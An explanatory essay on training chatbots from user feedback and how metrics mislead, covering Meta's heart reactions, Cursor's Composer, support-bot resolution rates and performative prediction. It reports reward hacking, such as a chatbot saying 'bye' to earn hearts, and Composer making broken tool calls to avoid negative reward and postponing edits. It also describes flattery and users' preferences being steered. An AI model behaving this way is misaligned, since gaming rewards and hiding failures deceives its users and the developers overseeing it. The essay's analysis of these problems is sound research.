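How far *V* and *B* conflict depends on the signal. *Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue* (Pang, Roller and colleagues, 2023) compared several signals on Meta's BlenderBot. The researchers used 3.1 million of the bot's messages and people's responses to train classifiers to predict whether a user would reply at all, write at least 20 words, or write at least five words that sounded joyful. For each test conversation, the bot wrote 20 candidate replies and a classifier picked one. Crowdworkers compared the pick with the bot's usual reply,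 and a language model labelled the faults in each.

| Signal used to pick the reply | Crowdworkers preferred new / usual reply | Controversial | Unfriendly |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (usual reply) | – | 17% | 9% |
| User replies at all | 32% / 33% | 24.5% | 12.5% |
| User writes at least 20 words | 43% / 31% | 17% | 12.5% |
| User writes at least 5 joyful words | 36.5% / 27% | 8.5% | 6% |

Choosing replies to keep the user talking raised the predicted chance of an answer from 0.957 to 0.999, but crowdworkers liked these replies no better than the usual ones. More of them were also controversial, possibly because provoking people tends to get an answer. Crowdworkers preferred replies chosen to draw long answers, although more of those were unfriendly. Replies chosen to elicit joy did better on all three measures.

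With only 200 replies per signal, the increase in unfriendliness from 9% to 12.5% amounts to seven replies. The crowdworkers were also judging single replies in other people's conversations. A signal based on joy has its own *B*, too. Pang and colleagues add that a bot that avoids controversy may also avoid serious subjects, such as social injustice or someone's bad day.

### Love reactions at Meta

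Han and colleagues tried the method on live users. Meta AI chatbot users can press and hold a reply to leave a heart, or "Love" reaction, and about 0.1% of replies get one. The researchers chose hearts because Meta had enough of them, their meaning was clear, and people who gave more were more likely to come back.

Users whose rate of heart reactions was 10 percentage points higher on their first day had 8% higher odds of being active 8 to 14 days later, an odds ratio of 1.08. Odds here are the probability of returning divided by the probability of not returning. The odds ratio was 1.05 for thumbs-ups and 0.93 for thumbs-downs. The analysis adjusted for several differences between users, including how many prompts they sent on the first day.

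The researchers then trained a reward model on a million replies to predict which would get a heart. To check it, they used it to score the replies that ten versions of the chatbot, which Meta had not directly trained to earn hearts, gave to the same 10,000 prompts. Each version's average score had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in how often users gave hearts when Meta tested that version on them.

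Finally, they trained three versions of a chatbot that differed only in how much weight the training gave to predicted hearts. Separate reward models scored helpfulness and safety, which had weights of 0.7 and 0.3 in all three versions. At each step the model wrote four replies and learned from the best one, as in the examples with *n* = 4, but it repeated this for about 10,000 steps. An A/B test then compared the three versions on at least a million prompts each.

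| | Baseline | Moderate | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on predicted hearts | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Hearts from users, compared with baseline | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Average helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations on test prompts | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Messages containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The new versions were more cheerful and used more exclamation marks. Both asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline. They also said goodbye more, a plausible way to earn hearts because people often leave one as they finish a conversation. In the training data, a message containing "bye" was twice as likely as the average message to get a heart. In one sample conversation, the moderate version answered a greeting with a farewell. The aggressive version said "bye" turn after turn to a user who was typing gibberish. Han and colleagues call this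 reward hacking, which means raising the reward in ways that don't serve its purpose.

### Were the users better off?

The study gives good evidence that a company can predict which replies will get hearts and that training on hearts produces more of them. Users were randomly assigned to a version, so the 28% increase isn't a result of happier people choosing the more cheerful chatbot, though the paper treats every prompt as independent when it calculates the uncertainty of that figure. But the test measured how often users gave hearts, which was also what the training rewarded. Whether the increase means users were better off depends on how well hearts reflect a benefit to them.

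The correlation of 0.95 is between predicted and actual hearts, so it doesn't show whether hearts are linked to anything else. Return visits are a separate measure, but people who give hearts on their first day may already like chatbots and would have returned anyway. Even if the link between hearts and return visits were entirely causal, the effect would be tiny. The aggressive version raised the heart rate from about 0.1% of replies to 0.128%, an increase of 0.028 percentage points. If an increase of 10 points raises the odds of returning by 8%, an increase of 0.028 points raises them by about 0.02%.

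The fall in helpfulness is somewhat concerning. If the scores follow the Bradley–Terry formula, a gap of 0.25 points means that an annotator would prefer the baseline's reply to the aggressive version's about 56% of the time. For the moderate version, the figure is 52%. Helpfulness fell even though it had the largest weight in the training reward. Because it was part of that reward, its score isn't an outside measure of success either.

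Some users may well have benefited, since the increase in hearts was largest in role-play, relationship support and casual chat, where warmth can be much of what people want. There is less reason to expect a benefit on questions of fact, because the researchers found that their reward model was poor at distinguishing true answers from false ones. They expected it to improve only tone or style.

Han and colleagues acknowledge much of this. They describe hearts as a practical stand-in for users' true satisfaction, which they don't claim to optimise. They warn that the reward model, used alone, would give too much weight to a positive tone. They defend the method by arguing that annotators are only a stand-in for users too. They recommend using predicted hearts to block bad releases, but only alongside checks on helpfulness, factuality and safety. They prefer the moderate version, and suggest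 that future training could reward hearts only when a reply also scores high on helpfulness.

This is a reasonable argument for using hearts as one source of information about what people like, but a 28% increase in hearts does not mean that satisfaction rose by 28%.

Thumbs-ups have similar problems. Nie and colleagues concluded that models of user signals were unsuitable as direct rewards for reinforcement learning on Meta's AI characters, for four reasons:

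- Users tend not to rate a clarifying question but do rate the final answer, so the models favoured long answers over asking what the user meant.
- Users often tap thumbs-up at the end of a chat, when flattery and pleasantries are common. Training on this encourages sycophancy, the fault that OpenAI found in its April 2025 update to ChatGPT.
- The ratio of positive to negative ratings differs between, say, romantic role-play and image generation, so a model can predict ratings from the type of conversation without judging the reply.
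- The models gave too much weight to how satisfied the user already seemed before the reply.

All four are part of *B*. Some do little harm in best-of-*n*, because a bonus that every candidate reply receives can't affect which one wins. But if romantic conversations get better ratings, a reply that steers the chat towards romance could win for that reason.

### Checking the reward against other measures

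One safeguard is to measure something the training didn't reward. Researchers did this with NJFun, one of the first dialogue systems to learn from real users, which told callers about things to do in New Jersey. *Optimizing Dialogue Management with Reinforcement Learning* (Singh, Litman and colleagues, 2011; first published in 2002) describes how NJFun learned when to ask open questions and when to confirm what it had heard. The reward was +1 if the system searched its database for exactly the right activity, place and time of day, and −1 otherwise.

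The system first made these choices at random in 311 calls, then applied what it had learned to 124 calls with new people. The share of completed tasks rose from 52% to 64% (p = 0.059, just above the usual 0.05 cutoff for statistical significance). Callers also rated the system on five questions, such as how easy it was to use and whether they would use it regularly. None of these ratings changed significantly, and three of the five averages fell slightly.

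Callers may still have benefited. Finding the right winery is closer to what a caller wants than a rating is, and with only 21 people in the final test, a modest change in the ratings could easily have been missed. The callers were also AT&T employees carrying out assigned tasks, so they may not have cared much about the winery. But the result shows that the rewarded measure can improve clearly without a matching improvement in what users report.

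The average also combined different results for beginners and experienced callers. On people's last four tasks, completion rose from 46% to 69%. On their first two, it fell from 66% to 55%, though this could be due to chance. Singh and colleagues suggest that the system had adapted to people who already knew how to use it.

In *Dynamic Planning in Open-Ended Dialogue using Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Cohen, Ryu and colleagues at Google used different measures to train and evaluate a system that planned Google Assistant's conversations about animals. The system chose, for instance, whether to offer a fact, a sound or a quiz next. They trained it on ratings from about a dozen paid evaluators. They then tested eight versions on live users and judged them by "surrogate metrics" of engagement, including conversation length and whether people said "thank you" or "shut up".

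The evaluators' ratings did not match the live metrics. The version that did best with live users had received the lowest average rating from evaluators, 5.17 on a scale from −3 to 7. The version with the highest rating, 6.53, slightly shortened conversations and drew 27% more negative comments. Cohen and colleagues think evaluators behave differently from real users, for instance by continuing after a conversation becomes awkward. The ratings also varied a lot, so some of the mismatch may be noise.

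Google deployed the version with the largest gain in engagement. Compared with the existing system, conversations were about 30% longer, explicit thanks rose by 32%, and explicit complaints fell by 18%. But the new version also ended 20% more of its turns with a question, and uncooperative answers, such as "no" when it offered more, rose by 112%. Cohen and colleagues see this as a good strategy because the assistant risks a "no" to find out what the user wants. The fall in complaints supports their view. The rise in thanks is weaker evidence. If it is an increase in the number of thank-you messages and not in their rate, conversations that are 30% longer would account for nearly all of it. The extra questions could also lengthen a conversation without making it better.

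Picking a version this way is a form of best-of-*n*, with versions in place of replies and engagement as *M*. For eight versions, *z<sub>n</sub>* is 1.42. So engagement became an in-loop metric when Google used it to choose the winner, even though it played no part in training.

Recent production systems are often judged by the same measure they are trained to improve. *AIGQ* (2026) describes a language model that suggests searches on the home page of Taobao, a Chinese shopping site. The model isn't a chatbot, but it is also trained on user feedback. Its reward is based on how often people click, and daily updates from this feedback raised the click-through rate in a ten-day A/B test. A separate thirty-day test of the whole system also measured orders, which rose by 10.3%. Orders are harder to inflate than clicks because people have to pay for them. But they measure the benefit to the shop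 more directly than the benefit to the shopper, who may regret the purchase.

Nie and colleagues give an example of a second measure showing a failure. They track how often the reward model scores a new version's replies higher than the old version's. For successful versions, this win rate was usually between 50% and 65% on messages from the public. For version 12 it rose to 70.7%, the highest so far. But on messages from internal testing the win rate fell to 43.7%, and in the A/B test the depth of engagement dropped by 2.9% while breadth hardly changed. The new version had also started using far more emojis.

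One likely reason is that reward models go out of date as the chatbot and its users change. A reward model trained on comparisons up to September 2024 agreed with annotators on 72.5% of comparisons from that period, but on 57.5% of those from late December. Guessing would give 50%. A chatbot that quickly learns to score highly can soon be writing replies that the reward model was never trained to judge.

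Better reward models would not prevent every side effect. In another experiment, the team removed all emojis from replies before the reward model scored them, so emojis could not affect the score. The chatbot's emoji use still rose from an average of 0.2 per reply to 0.48 over 120 training steps, because it copied and amplified the style of the earlier conversation.

After version 12, Meta decided to keep the win rate below 65%, and ideally around 60%. The next three versions did better, although a threshold based on one failure and a handful of successes is only a rule of thumb. Checking the reward model against engagement worked because engagement was measured separately, from real users' behaviour, but engagement itself had no such check. Meta also monitored replies for faults such as needless refusals and a preachy tone, but it reports no measure of whether the people who chatted more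 were better off.

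## When the chatbot affects which results are counted

The calculations so far have assumed that every reply gets a score, but many don't, and the chatbot influences which ones do. If it annoys some customers into leaving before they rate it, the average rating rises even though nobody had a better conversation. This can distort a company's record of single replies, whole conversations, and its users as a group.

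### Recorded and unrecorded cases

Let *Y* be the result of a case, for instance 1 if a coding assistant solves a task and 0 if it fails. Let *R* be 1 if the company records the case and 0 if it doesn't. The company wants the average of *Y* over all cases, but it can only calculate the average over cases with *R* = 1. The recorded average exceeds the true one by

cov(*Y*, *R*) / *P*(*R* = 1),

where *P*(*R* = 1) is the share of cases that the company records. If failures go missing more often than successes, the covariance is positive and the recorded average is too high. If recording has nothing to do with the result, there is no bias, however few cases the company records.

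Suppose a coding assistant solves 70 of 100 tasks, or 70%. If 25 of the 30 failures are not logged, the log contains 70 successes and 5 failures, a success rate of 93%. The formula gives the same gap. The covariance is 0.70 − 0.70 × 0.75 = 0.175, and dividing it by 0.75 gives 23 percentage points.

When a company compares two versions, a constant error does little harm because it cancels out. But the policy can affect *R*, so the error can differ between them. The difference between their recorded averages is then the true difference plus the change in the error. Random assignment doesn't remove that change, because it makes the two groups of users alike but not the cases that reach the log. If all of the old version's failures reach the log and 25 of the new version's don't, two equally good versions will appear to differ by 23 points.

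Training on the recorded cases makes the problem worse, because keeping a failure out of the log raises the chatbot's score just as solving the task would, and may be much easier.

### Broken tool calls and postponed edits

Cursor's model Composer edits code on request and learns partly from live use. In March 2026, Cursor published two examples from Composer in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues.

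Composer works through tool calls, which are structured commands to read a file or run a program. Cursor originally discarded examples with invalid calls from the training data, so those examples never earned a negative reward. As a result, Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks it would probably fail.

Broken calls can become more common even if no one rewards them. Suppose the reward is +1 for a solved task and −1 for a failed one. On a task with a 20% chance of success, a genuine attempt has an expected reward of 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6, while a broken call in effect gets 0. Training makes genuine attempts at such tasks less likely, and because the probabilities of everything the model might do must add up to 1, broken calls become more likely. On a task with a 90% chance of success, a genuine attempt has an expected reward of +0.8, so the model keeps making genuine attempts at these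 tasks, and successes make up a growing share of the log.

In the other example, Composer learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions. Part of its reward came from the edits it made, and it couldn't lose reward for code it hadn't written. Asking is often right when a request is ambiguous, but because of a quirk in the reward function, the incentive to ask never reversed. Without intervention, the editing rate would have dropped steeply.

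Cursor fixed the tool-call problem by including broken calls as negative examples. It noticed the decline in editing through monitoring, then changed the reward function to stabilise the editing rate.

The company also reports an A/B test in which live training improved Composer 1.5. Edits stayed in users' code 2.28% more often, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and replies came 10.3% faster. These are sensible things to measure, but a model that avoided risky edits could improve on all three. Take an invented set of 100 requests:

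| | Edits everything | Asks a question on 30 risky requests |
|---|---|---|
| Easy edits that last (90% do) | 54 of 60 | 54 of 60 |
| Risky edits that last (50% do) | 20 of 40 | 5 of 10 |
| Share of edits that last | 74% | 84% |
| Requests that get a lasting edit | 74 | 59 |

The model that asks questions looks better when results are counted per edit and worse when they are counted per request, unless its questions lead to good edits later. It would probably also reply faster, since a question is shorter than an edit, and get fewer complaints about bad code. Cursor was monitoring the editing rate, which makes this explanation less likely, but the company doesn't report how often each version in the test made an edit.

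### Whether real users expose reward hacks

Jackson and colleagues argue that live training makes reward hacking more likely but also harder to get away with. In a simulation, a model that cheats gets a higher score. Real users are less forgiving because they are trying to get work done, so each attempted hack is in effect a bug report. If the reward captures what users want, raising it makes the model better by definition.

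Users sometimes expose a bad metric. According to GitHub's *The road to better completions*, the company built the original version of its coding assistant Copilot to get the highest possible acceptance rate. GitHub later realised this could favour many short, simple suggestions, and users said the approach didn't reflect what they needed. The company now also optimises for the number of characters that programmers accept and then keep.

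But the reward may not capture what users want. Cursor had discarded examples with broken tool calls, so the training data did not show any annoyance those calls caused. Cursor says it caught the postponed edits through monitoring, but monitoring only works for metrics that someone has thought to track. Composer also gets its feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit, so a bug that appears a month later does not affect the reward.

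Simulations also have an advantage that the argument overlooks. On a fixed list of test tasks, a broken tool call counts as a failure, because the task stays in the total. Cursor built such a list, CursorBench, from its own engineers' coding sessions and runs it before each release.

A simulation can lose this advantage if engineers discard cases. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) discusses whether to leave out training attempts that exceed the length limit. Other researchers had reported mixed results from doing so, and one group found that it made a model's outputs lengthen too quickly. Cursor saw no benefit in small trials and kept the overlong attempts. Both episodes suggest that keeping failures in the data matters more than having real users.

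Sometimes a model should leave a case out. Cursor's autocomplete feature, Tab, suggests code as people type. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, illustrate its training with a reward of 0.75 for a suggestion the user accepts, −0.25 for one the user rejects, and 0 for showing nothing. If *p* is the chance of acceptance, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is

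0.75*p* − 0.25(1 − *p*) = *p* − 0.25,

so the model should stay silent when *p* is below 25%. The real reward is more complicated, but the new model did make 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. Since 0.79 × 1.28 is 1.01, the number of accepted suggestions hardly changed, assuming people typed as much as before. Programmers got about the same amount of useful code with fewer interruptions. That is an improvement, but it isn't 28% more help.

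### Silence as a resolution

A common measure in customer service is the containment rate, the share of conversations that a chatbot handles without passing them to a human agent. The chatbot vendor Botpress calculates it by subtracting the share of escalated conversations from one. If 100 of 1,000 conversations go to an agent, containment is 90%, no matter how many customers in the other 900 gave up. Ada, another vendor, says the measure falls short and recommends counting automated resolutions.

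Resolution rates are meant to be stricter, but they can rely on silence too, as Intercom's does. The pricing page for Fin, its support chatbot, calls a silent departure after an answer an "assumed resolution". A fuller version, Sher, in *Fin AI Agent outcomes*, adds the case of a customer who asks for a person and then goes quiet while Fin is collecting details. The rules work out like this:

| What the customer does | Does Intercom count a resolution? |
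|---|---|
| Writes "that helped" | Yes |
| Says nothing for 24 hours after an answer | Yes |
| Finds the answer frustrating and just leaves | Yes, and it charges $0.99 |
| Asks for a person, then goes quiet when asked for details | Yes, if the company has turned on that setting |
| Leaves after Fin asks a clarifying question | No |
| Shows frustration that Fin detects, and gets a person | No |
| Comes back to the same conversation for more help | No, Intercom deducts it |

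Silence is often a good sign, since someone who wanted to know when a refund would arrive has no particular reason to say thank you. Some informal evidence also suggests that the errors can be small. In a thread on Intercom's forum, *Does anyone track whether customers come back on a different channel*, evidueMaker (2026) asked whether anyone had checked for customers who email or phone after an apparent resolution. Intercom's deduction misses these customers because they start a new conversation. One participant, whose company has about 2,000 conversations a month, had found only a handful of resolutions where the customer was still struggling, and in most of those Fin's original answer had been good. But this is one company's experience, and its own staff judged the answers.

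The thread also raises a problem with chatbots that take actions. A customer who is told that a refund is on its way may leave happy even if the refund never went through. An evaluator can find this failure in the payment records but not in the conversation.

Training a chatbot on these rules could also make it guess what customers mean and ask too few questions, whereas Cursor's reward encouraged too many. Suppose 100 customers send vague requests. If the bot guesses, it is right for 40, and half of the other 60 leave without complaining. Those 30 count as resolved, so the resolution rate is 70%. If the bot asks a question first, it helps 65 customers, and the other 35 don't reply and count as unresolved. The resolution rate falls to 65%, even though the bot helped 25 more people.

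A resolution rate also depends on which conversations are included in the total. In mid-2026, Intercom changed the resolution rate for Fin to leave out conversations in which the bot was active but had no chance to answer. In the company's example, Fin was active in 750 of 1,000 conversations, had a chance to answer in 500 and resolved 250. The old resolution rate was 250/750, or 33%, and the new one is 250/500, or 50%. Under both definitions, Fin resolved 25% of all 1,000 conversations. Intercom explained the change openly, and the new rate is arguably a better measure of Fin's answers, but a manager who compared June with August could easily mistake the higher rate for an improvement in Fin.

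Some vendors require more than silence to count a conversation as resolved. Zendesk's *About automated resolutions for AI agents* requires 72 hours of inactivity and an AI evaluation confirming that the reply was relevant, but a relevant reply can still fail to solve the problem. Fin's *Resolution Rate vs. Deflection Rate* warns that vendors have a conflict of interest when their own AI grades their work, especially if billing depends on the grade. The same page recommends Fin's own score, which also comes from an AI assessment.

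### What outside checks have found

In *Silent Abandonment in Text-Based Contact Centers*, Castellanos, Yom-Tov and colleagues (2025) measured how often silence means that a customer gave up, though in chats with human agents. They studied customers who sent a message while waiting in a queue but wrote nothing after an agent became available. Some had read the agent's answer and were satisfied, and others had left long before. As far as the researchers know, all companies assume that these customers received service, which inflates the companies' quality figures.

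Across 17 companies, such cases made up between 3% and 70% of conversations, averaging 22%. At one American telecommunications company, they made up 24.4%. The researchers trained a model to classify these conversations from their text, and it classified about half the customers as having abandoned the queue. Chatbots answer immediately, so people leave them for other reasons, and the proportion who give up may be quite different. But a company that treats silence as success could also be counting people who gave up.

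Even basic counts can be unreliable. *Opportunities Exist to Improve the Quality of Chat Applications* (2026), an audit by the US Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration, examined chats about unpaid taxes at the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), where people go through a simple chatbot to reach a member of staff. When the IRS analysed performance, it left out people who gave up before reaching anyone. Leaving them out raises the share of chats counted as resolved in 2023 and 2024 from 46% to 58%. Even the resolved chats included some where staff had only referred the person to another part of the IRS.

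These percentages are approximate, because the reports contained 22,628 more resolution codes than chats, and one report showed an employee handling 603 chats at once. But the percentages suggest how much excluding some chats can hide. The number of people who gave up before reaching anyone roughly tripled between 2023 and 2024, and that rise accounted for nearly two-thirds of the increase in unresolved chats.

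The IRS chatbot also had a short survey, which it offered only to people who didn't go on to a staff member. They were told that the IRS was collecting their feedback, but officials told TIGTA that they neither collected nor reviewed the answers. The Taxpayer Advocate Service's *The IRS Does Not Accurately Measure the Quality of Telephone Service* found that the agency's phone surveys similarly miss many unsuccessful calls, such as those that are disconnected. It asked the IRS to measure whether its chatbots resolve people's issues.

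Companies can also have an AI model read every conversation and judge whether it failed. This avoids relying on silence or on the few users who leave ratings, but the judge needs checking too. *Designing Reliable LLM-as-a-Judge Measurement Systems for Multi-Turn Business Agents* (Luo and Gao, 2026) describes one such judge at Meta. Its score is the share of real failures it catches minus the share of good conversations it wrongly flags. A perfect judge scores 1, and one that flags conversations at random scores 0.

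Meta had used its judge for over a year before first checking it this way against audited human labels. For failures that were the chatbot's fault, the judge scored −0.022, no better than chance. After repeated audits and revisions, it reached 0.550, close to the 0.611 for human review.

If the false-alarm rate is *f* and the judge's score is *J*, then a true failure rate of *p* produces an observed rate of *f* + *Jp*. With *J* = 0.55, a 10-point increase in the true rate raises the observed rate by only 5.5 points. This comparison works only if the judge makes errors at the same rates on both versions. If a new version sounds more confident when it is wrong, the judge might miss more of its failures, so the observed rate could fall while the true rate rises. Luo and Gao recommend measuring the judge again whenever the product changes.

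### When users leave

Ratings can rise when users leave, just as average depth did in the earlier example. Suppose 1,000 people try a chatbot. It helps 500 of them, who rate it 80 out of 100, and does nothing for the other 500, who rate it 40. The average is 60. By the next month, 10% of the people it helped and 60% of the others have stopped using it. The average among those who remain is

(450 × 80 + 200 × 40) / 650 = 67.7.

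The average rating has risen by 7.7 points although no user benefited. If the company had meanwhile released an update that lowered every user's rating by 5 points, the average would still have risen, to 62.7. A company that checks its user numbers would notice the departures, unless enough new people were signing up to replace those who left.

The people who remain also supply the data for the next version. *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization* (Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues, 2018) shows how this can turn a small difference between groups into a large one. In the paper's model, each user has a loss, which measures how badly the system serves them, and users with higher losses are more likely to leave. Engineers then retrain the system to minimise the average loss of its current users.

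One of their examples can be read as a choice of reply length. Half the users want short replies (−1 on a length scale) and half want long ones (+1). The system has to use one length for everybody, and a user's loss is the squared distance between that length and the one they want. When the groups are equal in size, a length of 0 gives the lowest average loss, and everyone has a loss of 1. After each round, a share *e*<sup>−loss</sup> of each group stays, which is 37% at a loss of 1, and equal numbers of new users join both groups.

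Suppose that by chance the group that likes long replies becomes 1% larger and the other 1% smaller. Retraining makes replies slightly longer, so more of the larger group stay and more of the smaller group leave. The equations imply that while the imbalance is small, it grows by a factor of 3/*e*, or about 1.10, each round, and so doubles in about seven rounds. Eventually the system gives the larger group exactly what it wants, and the other has a loss of 4. Only 2% of the neglected group then stay from one round to the next, but the average loss looks excellent because they make up so little of the data.

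This outcome depends on how readily people leave. If half of each group stayed at the balanced point, and an extra point of loss made only another 20% of the group leave, the imbalance would shrink by about 10% each round. A chatbot can also adjust its replies to each person, so it doesn't have to use one length for everyone. But all its users still share one model, and training that improves it for some can make it worse for others.

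Hashimoto and colleagues also tested the idea on text autocomplete, training systems on different mixtures of tweets in African-American English and Standard American English. A thousand paid participants each retyped ten tweets with the help of one system, then rated it and said whether they would continue to use it. The researchers used these answers to simulate how the user population would change. The results are useful evidence that the mixture in the training data affects how satisfied people are, but the study did not observe users leaving a product. The assigned tweets also may not have been in the participants' own dialect.

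People sometimes leave a system for reasons other than poor service. *Group Retention when Using Machine Learning in Sequential Decision Making* (2019) notes that users of speaker verification may stay if the system classifies them correctly, while loan applicants may stay if they are approved, whether or not the loan is a good idea. Similarly, a chatbot could lose the users it tells unwelcome truths and keep the ones it flatters. Retraining it on data from those who stay would then make it more flattering.

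### What reweighting and worst-case methods can repair

If a company knows how likely each kind of case is to be logged, it can correct the average by giving more weight to the kinds less likely to be logged. In the example with 1,000 users, 90% of the people the chatbot helped stayed, so each person who stayed counts as 1/0.9 ≈ 1.11 people. Only 40% of the others stayed, so each of those who stayed counts as 1/0.4 = 2.5 people. With these weights, each group again counts as 500 people, and the average returns to 60.

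Reweighting assumes that within each group, the people who stayed resemble the people who left. Suppose that the 500 people the chatbot didn't help would still rate it 40 on average, but the 200 who stayed rate it 55 on average and the 300 who left would rate it 30. The average among everyone who stayed is 72.3. Reweighting lowers it to 67.5, still well above the true 60. This error can't be detected from the log, which contains no ratings from the people who left.

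Very rare signals are also hard to reweight. Since only about 0.1% of replies at Meta get a heart, each of those replies would have to stand for about a thousand others, and the estimate would depend heavily on a few users. If a certain kind of user never leaves a rating, there are no ratings from those users to reweight.

When a company can't justify these assumptions, it can still calculate how far off the average might be. The 650 remaining users in the original example contribute 44,000 rating points. If all 350 missing users would give 0, the average over the full thousand is 44, and if they would all give 100, it is 79. The true average of 60 is in that range, but so are averages that would mean a large gain or a large loss. The width of the range is the missing share multiplied by the length of the scale (35% of 100 points here), and more data from the users who stayed would not narrow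 it. For the coding assistant with 25 missing cases, the range is 70% to 95%, and the true value is 70%.

Extra information can narrow the range. At the telecommunications company, silent abandonment could be anywhere from 0% to 24.4% because some conversations had an uncertain ending. Castellanos and colleagues estimated it at 12.6% by classifying the text.

Engineers can also use worst-case reasoning when training the model. Hashimoto and colleagues propose distributionally robust optimisation, which minimises the highest average loss over many reweighted versions of the data instead of the ordinary average. Engineers must assume a minimum size for the smallest group, say 20% of users. The method puts an upper limit on the average loss of every group at least that large, without needing to know who belongs to it. In practice, training ignores cases with a loss below some threshold and gives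 extra weight to the worst ones.

In the autocomplete study, the robust method raised median satisfaction among people typing African-American English from 3.7 to 4.0 out of 5, and the simulated share who stayed from 70% to 85%. Results for Standard American English were slightly worse. In a separate simulation where ordinary retraining eventually failed for the smaller group, the robust method kept accuracy at about 80%.

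When used to train a chatbot, the method may put a lot of weight on noise or deliberate abuse, because someone typing gibberish can produce high losses and look like a neglected minority. It also protects people only against the loss that the engineers chose. If that loss is the absence of a thumbs-up, the method will train the chatbot to get a thumbs-up from every group, whether or not its replies help them. And it reweights only the data that the company has, so it can't help a group whose members have all left.

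## When the chatbot changes the people who rate it

People who keep using a chatbot can change too. Someone who has talked to a flattering assistant every day for six months may have come to expect praise, and may give a thumbs-up to a reply that would have annoyed them in the first week. If enough users change this way, the average rating rises even though nobody has left, no ratings are missing and the replies are no better.

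### Two ways to raise a rating

Suppose an old version of a chatbot has an average rating of 60. On its first day, a new version gets 62 from the same people, and six months later they give it 70. Only 2 of the 10 points come from replies that are better by the standards people had before. The other 8 come from a change in the people. If *M*(*v*, *u*) is the average rating that version *v* gets from users in state *u*, then

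*M*(new, later users) − *M*(old, earlier users) = [*M*(new, earlier users) − *M*(old, earlier users)] + [*M*(new, later users) − *M*(new, earlier users)],

or 10 = 2 + 8. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in a survey called *Performative Prediction*, divide a model's prediction error in a similar way. They call doing well under current conditions learning, and changing the conditions steering. A chart of average ratings contains the 60 and the 70 but not the 62, so it can't separate the two.

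Steering involves what Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, call auto-induced distributional shift, a change in an algorithm's inputs that the algorithm itself causes. The algorithm can change who its users are, as when dissatisfied people leave, or what a given user likes.

An algorithm can benefit from such a shift without planning it. Krueger and colleagues built a test in which a program predicts two random numbers that both average zero, so zero is the best guess for each. Guessing above 0.5 for one of them is wrong, but it stops the other from varying on the next turn, which makes that number easier to predict. With ordinary training, the program didn't learn to exploit this. The researchers then trained several copies at once and regularly replaced the worst fifth with copies of the best. These programs often learned to make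 the wrong guess, because the copies that made it did better over several turns.

Companies make a similar selection when they train versions of a chatbot on single replies and keep the one with the best metrics after a week or a month. Meta, for instance, runs week-long A/B tests and builds on the versions that win, which favors versions that make people more inclined to chat.

As a remedy, Krueger and colleagues also tried rotating the programs between environments so that none could benefit from changes it had caused. This worked in the simple tests but not in a simulated news recommender.

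### Retraining on data the model has shaped

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2021), in *Performative Prediction*, give the general theory of models that influence what they predict. Let *w* be a model's parameters, *D*(*w*) the distribution of data that appears once the model is in use, and ℓ(*Z*; *w*) its error on a data point *Z*. A model *w*\* is performatively stable if

*w*\* = the *w* that minimises the average of ℓ(*Z*; *w*) when *Z* comes from *D*(*w*\*).

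If a company releases the model, collects new data and retrains, it gets the same model back. Mathematicians call such a model a fixed point.

The paper's example is a coin whose bias depends on the forecast. The same arithmetic applies to a reward model that predicts what share of warm and plain replies will get a thumbs-up. Suppose it predicts ½ + *w* for warm replies and ½ − *w* for plain ones. Without the chatbot's influence, users would give a thumbs-up to 60% of warm replies. But the higher the reward model scores warmth, the warmer the chatbot becomes and the more users come to expect warmth, so the true share is ½ + 0.1 + 0.3*w* for warm replies and ½ − 0.1 − 0.3*w* for plain ones.

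A company that starts with *w* = 0 observes 60% for warm replies and retrains the model to predict 60%. Once that model is in use, the observed figure rises to 63%, then to 63.9% after another round, and settles at 64.3%, where *w* = 0.1 / (1 − 0.3) = 0.143. The prediction then matches the data exactly, so anyone who checks the reward model against new ratings will find it accurate, even though the model itself caused 4.3 of those percentage points.

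A model with *w* = 0.1 / (1 − 0.6) = 0.25 has the smallest possible average squared error, 0.225, compared with 0.230 for the stable model. It predicts 75% for warm replies when the true figure is 67.5%. This exaggeration pushes users towards stronger preferences, which makes them easier to predict, and that reduces the error by more than the exaggeration adds. So a company that looked for the lowest error after release would end up steering its users more.

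Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges to a stable point if the error function is smooth and strongly convex (roughly a bowl with one lowest point) and people respond weakly enough to the model. In the example, each round removes 70% of the remaining distance to that point. If people respond too strongly, retraining may never settle. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare a stable point to an echo chamber, because the data that a stable model produces never conflict with it.

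### Newer results on retraining

Two papers from 2026 show that retraining can settle under much weaker conditions. Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, allows the model's influence to be very large. Suppose the average outcome for an item is *q* + *βf*, where *f* is the model's current prediction, *β* is the strength of its influence, and *q* is the part that doesn't depend on the model. Hardt calls *q* the stable signal, and one of his examples is the quality of a video. If engineers penalise large predictions with a weight *δ*, each round of retraining turns *f* into

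(*q* + *βf*) / (1 + *δ*).

This converges to *q* / (1 + *δ* − *β*) whenever *β* lies between −(1 + *δ*) and 1 + *δ*. With a large enough penalty, the predictions end up proportional to *q* even if the model's influence is much larger than the signal.

Companies can also use the formula to measure their own influence. In the example with warm replies, where *δ* = 0, the prediction rose by 3 percentage points in one round and by 0.9 in the next, so the influence is 0.9/3 = 0.3. This calculation needs only three successive reward models, but it assumes that people respond to the model in the same way throughout, which may not be true of users who are getting used to a new product.

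The reassurance is weaker if some kinds of reply influence people more than others, a case that Hardt also analyses. Suppose accurate replies have a signal of 2 and an influence of 0.2, while flattering replies have a signal of 1 and an influence of 0.8. Without a penalty, retraining gives accuracy a value of 2/0.8 = 2.5 and flattery a value of 1/0.2 = 5, so flattery ranks higher despite its weaker signal. A penalty of *δ* = 1 puts accuracy back on top, with 1.11 for accuracy and 0.83 for flattery. However, *q* is only what people would reward if the model had no influence on them, so any liking for flattery they already had is part of the stable signal.

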